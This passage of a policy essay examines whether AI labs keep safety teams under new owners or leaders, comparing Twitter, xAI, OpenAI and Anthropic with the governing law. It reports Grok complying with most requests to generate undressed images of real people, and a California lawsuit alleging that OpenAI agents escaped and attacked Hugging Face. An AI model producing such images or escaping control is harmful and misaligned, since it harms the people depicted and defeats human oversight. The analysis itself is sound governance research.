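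The resignations probably did not cause the scandal. One person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X still had safety staff, who repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images, but they struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters were also poorly suited to the problem, because they caught child abuse material mainly by matching it against a database of known images, which would not include a newly generated picture.

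Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a system can scan images for children and make the AI more cautious when it finds them, but that this slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Weak guardrails did not hurt xAI's popularity in the short run. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December.

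Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed any bug immediately. X later announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team, which suggests that public pressure can partly reverse a leader's neglect of safety.

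Former employees doubted that much had changed. One who left early in 2026 told The Verge that xAI had let its safety team go and that safety was "a dead org" there (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). Another said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Both spoke anonymously, and the first account is hard to reconcile with the recruitment drive, unless xAI was replacing people it had lost. But Field found that an organisation chart Musk shared in February 2026 showed no safety team.

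Musk's answer was that "everyone's job is safety". According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, he said that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without large safety departments, and that such departments are often "fake" and exist to reassure outsiders. He has a point that a separate team can be powerless, as Microsoft's image-tool dispute suggests. But regulators can order a recall of unsafe cars or refuse to license a rocket launch, and Grok faced no comparable check before its release. Newton had also said two years earlier that companies give nearly the same official line after breaking up a safety team. X's staff had trouble finding someone responsible at xAI, which suggests that shared responsibility did not work well there.

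A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, gives a mixed picture of Musk. Kim joined in April 2024, partly because of Musk's public warnings about AI, and now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim says he pressed for stronger tests of whether Grok could help people make bioweapons, and studied its bias against some racial groups. He mostly blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, who he says called AI safety "useless". *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba led xAI's safety efforts as well as its research.

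Kim says Musk wanted proper safety testing and once stepped in when Ba tried to avoid tests that EU rules required. On 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on his work. Ba fired Kim three days later, shortly before Kim was due to present the work to the company's leadership. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply. The complaint says most of the safety team left afterwards. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

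These are one side's allegations, but they are compatible with what other former employees said, since Musk could have wanted tests for bias or dangerous knowledge while resisting limits on sexual images. If Kim is right, a leader's general support did little to help safety staff when their direct manager opposed their work.

### How close are these cases to Twitter's?

In November 2022, Elon Musk dismissed Twitter staff within days of taking control of the company. None of the cases at AI companies has followed that pattern.

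| Case | How people left | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2022 | The company dismissed nearly all of the META team and half of all staff | A new owner |
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | The company moved most of one team elsewhere, then eliminated it | Existing leaders |
| OpenAI's Superalignment, 2024 | Both heads resigned, then the company dissolved the team | Existing chief executive, mostly new board |
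| OpenAI's safety staff, 2026 | The company fired three people | Existing chief executive |
| xAI, 2025–26 | Three senior staff resigned; Ba allegedly fired Kim; accounts differ on the rest | Same owner throughout |

Among the labs Musk does not run, OpenAI has come closest to a change of control. Most of the directors who had fired Altman left when he returned, and more business-minded members replaced them. OpenAI ended Superalignment six months later. But Altman ran the company both before and after the crisis, and while many at Twitter had dreaded Musk, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman came back. Newton noted that their shares would be worth millions if OpenAI developed like an ordinary start-up. Employees with such a stake may be a weak check on a leader who neglects safety.

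SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 did not change who controlled xAI, since Musk already controlled both companies. Some people lost their jobs in the reorganisation that followed, but the number of safety staff at xAI had already been falling for months. The events at xAI are strong evidence about how Musk runs companies, but weaker evidence about labs run by anyone else.

Resignations are harder still to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" and writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not say why he was leaving, and Anthropic said he had not been its head of safety. A resignation can be a protest, as Leike's was, or an ordinary change of job. The company can also hire a replacement, and whether it does is a better test than the resignation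 itself.

Newton's account of slow decline under the same leaders therefore fits these cases better than a sudden purge does. Microsoft took five months to eliminate what was left of its team, and the Superalignment team had complained that it had too little computing power before its leaders left. Chowdhury's fear of a sale has not been tested at a leading lab, although Musk bid for OpenAI in 2025.

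## What could stop a new owner or leader from cutting safety work at an AI lab?

Twitter's directors could have blocked Musk's takeover, but once he owned the company, almost nobody could stop him from cutting safety work. When he took a large stake in 2022, they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover ruinously expensive for a buyer the board has not approved. They began negotiating once he showed he had the money. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo calculated in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (2023) that his price of $54.20 a share was about 38% above the earlier market price and gave the other shareholders an extra $10.3 billion.

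Twitter was a Delaware company. Under the state's *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, a board that has decided to sell the company must seek the best price for shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that refusing so high an offer would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform. Bebchuk and colleagues disagree, arguing that until the directors signed, Delaware law left them free to keep the poison pill in place on the grounds that the price was too low or that Musk threatened the company's culture.

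The directors could also have sold on better terms for staff. The agreement put no limit on layoffs and stopped Twitter from promising extra severance before the sale closed. Paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people dismissed in the first week would have cost $185 million, under 2% of the shareholders' gain. The agreement protected the pay of remaining staff for a year, but gave them no right to enforce that promise. A promise to keep the safety teams would have had the same weakness, because Musk would have made it to Twitter, which he controlled once the sale closed.

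Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) call the board's conduct "stakeholder amnesia" and argue that directors can bargain for staff and users in most deals, though this is harder in *Revlon* sales. Bebchuk and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect directors to do so. Two earlier studies, covering more than 220 acquisitions between them, found that company leaders generally ignored the interests of these groups when they sold. *The Horror! The Horror!*, a commentary on the case study, finds it unsurprising that directors put stockholders first. If ordinary boards do put stockholders first, an AI lab needs either directors with different duties or outside rules that still apply after a sale.

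Twitter had neither. Musk took the company private and became its sole director. No law required him to keep a safety team.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law specialist at UCLA, said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that the directors had to consider the offer because OpenAI was already planning to pay the nonprofit for giving up control. But they did not have to accept the highest bid, and could weigh the offer's effect on the mission and whether Musk could pay.

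The board unanimously rejected the bid within days. Its chair, Bret Taylor, had also chaired Twitter's board when it sold to Musk. He had much more freedom to refuse Musk when the seller was a nonprofit.

Still, this offer was easy to refuse. Altman had publicly turned Musk down within hours, though Chan Loui pointed out that the decision was not his to make. The directors could also challenge the price as too low. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, buyers usually pay 20–30% extra for control of a company, and sometimes as much as 70%, which would make control of OpenAI alone worth $60–210 billion at its rumoured value of $300 billion. In the newsletter's view, Musk mainly wanted to make OpenAI's planned restructuring more expensive. The mission gave the directors a legal ground to refuse an offer that OpenAI's leaders already disliked. Nobody knows whether the directors would refuse a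 generous buyer whom those leaders wanted.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object after setting conditions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it must approve any sale of the company. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the deal, but the agreement gives it no automatic veto, so it would have to go to court to block a deal.

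The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A safety committee of the Foundation's board can block a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, who stayed on as the committee's chair, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.

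These powers would make it hard for a hostile buyer to do what Musk did at Twitter. They constrain OpenAI's existing leaders much less, because the Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. A year after the deal, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, were not also on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

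The Foundation can also give up its control, because its powers come from a special class of stock that its board may surrender after notifying California. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that shareholders could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission. Even so, the group, which had campaigned against the original plan, called the final version a substantial improvement.

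None of the conditions requires OpenAI to keep a safety team. The safety committee has an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, and closing a safety team might count as such an action. But a document that OpenAI has not published apparently sets the limits of the committee's powers. The press reported the end of the Mission Alignment team less than four months after OpenAI accepted the conditions.

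### Anthropic's Trust and xAI's legal form

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, which elects four of the seven directors. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the right to fill the other three seats (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). Amazon and Google hold shares without votes. According to the prospectus, ordinary investors generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote.

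An outsider therefore cannot buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. The founders' extra votes pass to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds them. A buyer could then try to win over the shareholders, but a merger would still need approval from a board whose members were mostly chosen by the Trust.

The Trust is less secure against the founders. The founders and employees can together overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing for the share sale. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The Trust can also lose its majority in practice. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, one of its four board seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*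 (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. While the seat was empty, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others if the chief executive sided against them.

Being a public benefit corporation does little by itself to protect safety work. It would have let Twitter's directors consider other interests besides the price, which is why Gadinis thinks it matters in a sale. But Chan Loui calls the Delaware version "purely aspirational" compared with the legal duties of a charity. Only shareholders, not users or dismissed staff, can sue directors for balancing those interests badly.

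xAI shows how easily a company can drop the form. Musk registered it as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, and it had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. It has no trust or nonprofit above it, and Musk controls SpaceX, its parent. At xAI, no one inside the company can overrule him on safety.

### Staff and customers

Staff can threaten to leave. This did not work at Twitter because Musk wanted fewer employees. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, the workforce fell from about 7,500 to 1,800 in four months. A mass exit would hurt an AI lab more, because labs compete hard for researchers. But safety staff are a minority at every lab, and the other employees may want something different. OpenAI's employees used their leverage in 2023 to bring back Altman, and at Anthropic the employees' votes could help the founders override the Trust.

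A lab also needs some safety work to sell its models. Companies will not let an AI agent into their systems if it might leak or delete their data. Much of the training that makes a model useful also makes it refuse dangerous requests. The first business risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is models behaving in unintended or harmful ways. Any leader who cares about revenue has a reason to keep the staff who prevent such behavior.

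Customers reward only the safety they can see, though. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the escape of its agents and their attack on Hugging Face (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but deliberately removes or omits them in experiments, and that it missed signs that its agents had escaped. A company could cut the kind of work these allegations describe without any customer noticing. Customers also don't always want more caution, as the rise in Grok downloads during the image scandal showed. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether American labs will relax their models' limits as they compete with less restricted Chinese models.

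### What regulators achieved at Twitter

Musk inherited some legal duties when he bought Twitter. In May 2022 the company had paid $150 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case, which alleged that it had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising. The settlement included an order requiring a privacy and security programme, named staff to run it and regular outside assessments. The order applied to the company no matter who owned it, and in 2023 a federal judge refused the company's request to end it.

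The FTC order did not keep the people who ran privacy and security at Twitter in their jobs, and several of them resigned in November 2022. But it gave the security employees who remained a reason to refuse an instruction from Musk. In December he told staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees feared this would break the order and had colleagues search the systems for the writers instead.

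Australia's eSafety Commissioner could demand information from X, and in June 2023 she sent it a transparency notice on online hate. After two extensions, X still sent answers that were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant, and the regulator formally found that it had not complied, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. The finding came with no fine, but the notice produced the best public figures on the staff cuts.

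X tested in court whether a change of control could end such a duty. eSafety had fined it A$610,500 for failing to properly answer a separate notice about child abuse material. X argued that Twitter, Inc., which had received the notice, no longer existed because it had merged into X Corp. Australia's Federal Court rejected this argument in 2024, and X lost its appeal the following year.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to have a compliance team that is independent of the business and has enough authority and resources. A company cannot remove the team's head without the approval of its management body. This protects the people who check that the company obeys the law, but the company still decides how many moderators and safety engineers to employ. The Act also requires platforms to report how many moderators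 they have. In 2024 the European Commission saw from these reports that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% in a few months, and demanded an explanation. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and restricted access for researchers, but not for the staff cuts.

### Rules for AI labs

The labs' own promises have proved easy to weaken. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had softened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. All four did so without a change of owner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns, but anyone can compare the companies' published policies over time.

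Newer rules turn some promises into duties. They protect different things:

| Measure | Safety team | Safety process | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required, though some staff have protection from retaliation | A company must follow its own published plan | Safety plans and model reports to the public, serious incidents to the state |
| EU AI Act | Not required | Makers of the most capable models must test for and reduce serious risks | Mostly to regulators |
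| White House accord | Required | Outside audits, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow | No general duty to publish |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A new owner could not simply ignore the old safety plan, but could rewrite it if the company published the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not extend that protection to reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR, so it may not have helped the researcher who says OpenAI fired him over his contact with METR.

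The EU AI Act's requirements to test for and reduce risks are harder for a company to rewrite because they are law. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act comes closest to protecting a safety team, because companies that sign its safety chapter, as xAI did, promise to give the people managing serious risks enough staff, money and computing power. Kim's account of Musk insisting on EU-required tests at xAI suggests that the law can affect decisions inside a company.

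Only the White House accord explicitly requires safety teams. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form them and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX would have to rebuild what former employees say xAI had let go. But the commitments, signed with President Trump on 29 September, are voluntary, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the framework as self-regulatory. A company could form a team by the deadline and shrink it a year later. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of January 2027, may make that harder.

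### The risk of paperwork

Legal duties may also change safety work for the worse. Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that the field is shifting from making platforms healthier to proving legal compliance. Compliance staff look for ways to satisfy a rule, and a company can do that without making anyone safer. On this view, a lab could keep a full safety department whose staff spent their days writing reports.

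Replying to a draft article in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) found it strange to credit self-governance with real results when Meta was rolling back its hate-speech rules and Grok was producing extremist posts. He blamed the recent harms on companies that did not fear the consequences, and thought social pressure and the threat of regulation were behind many of trust and safety's best achievements.

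The timing of Twitter's cuts supports Jackson's argument. Musk made his deepest cuts in 2022, before the Digital Services Act applied to the platform, so a culture of compliance cannot explain them. Citron and Waldman's worry applies better to SB 53, because under that law a company writes the plan that the state then judges it against.

Jackson liked their proposal for a union to strengthen the position of trust-and-safety workers. A union could bargain over dismissals, which none of the AI laws above provides for. But he doubted that workers could build one soon, because a campaign led by technology executives had weakened the federal agency that protects union organising.
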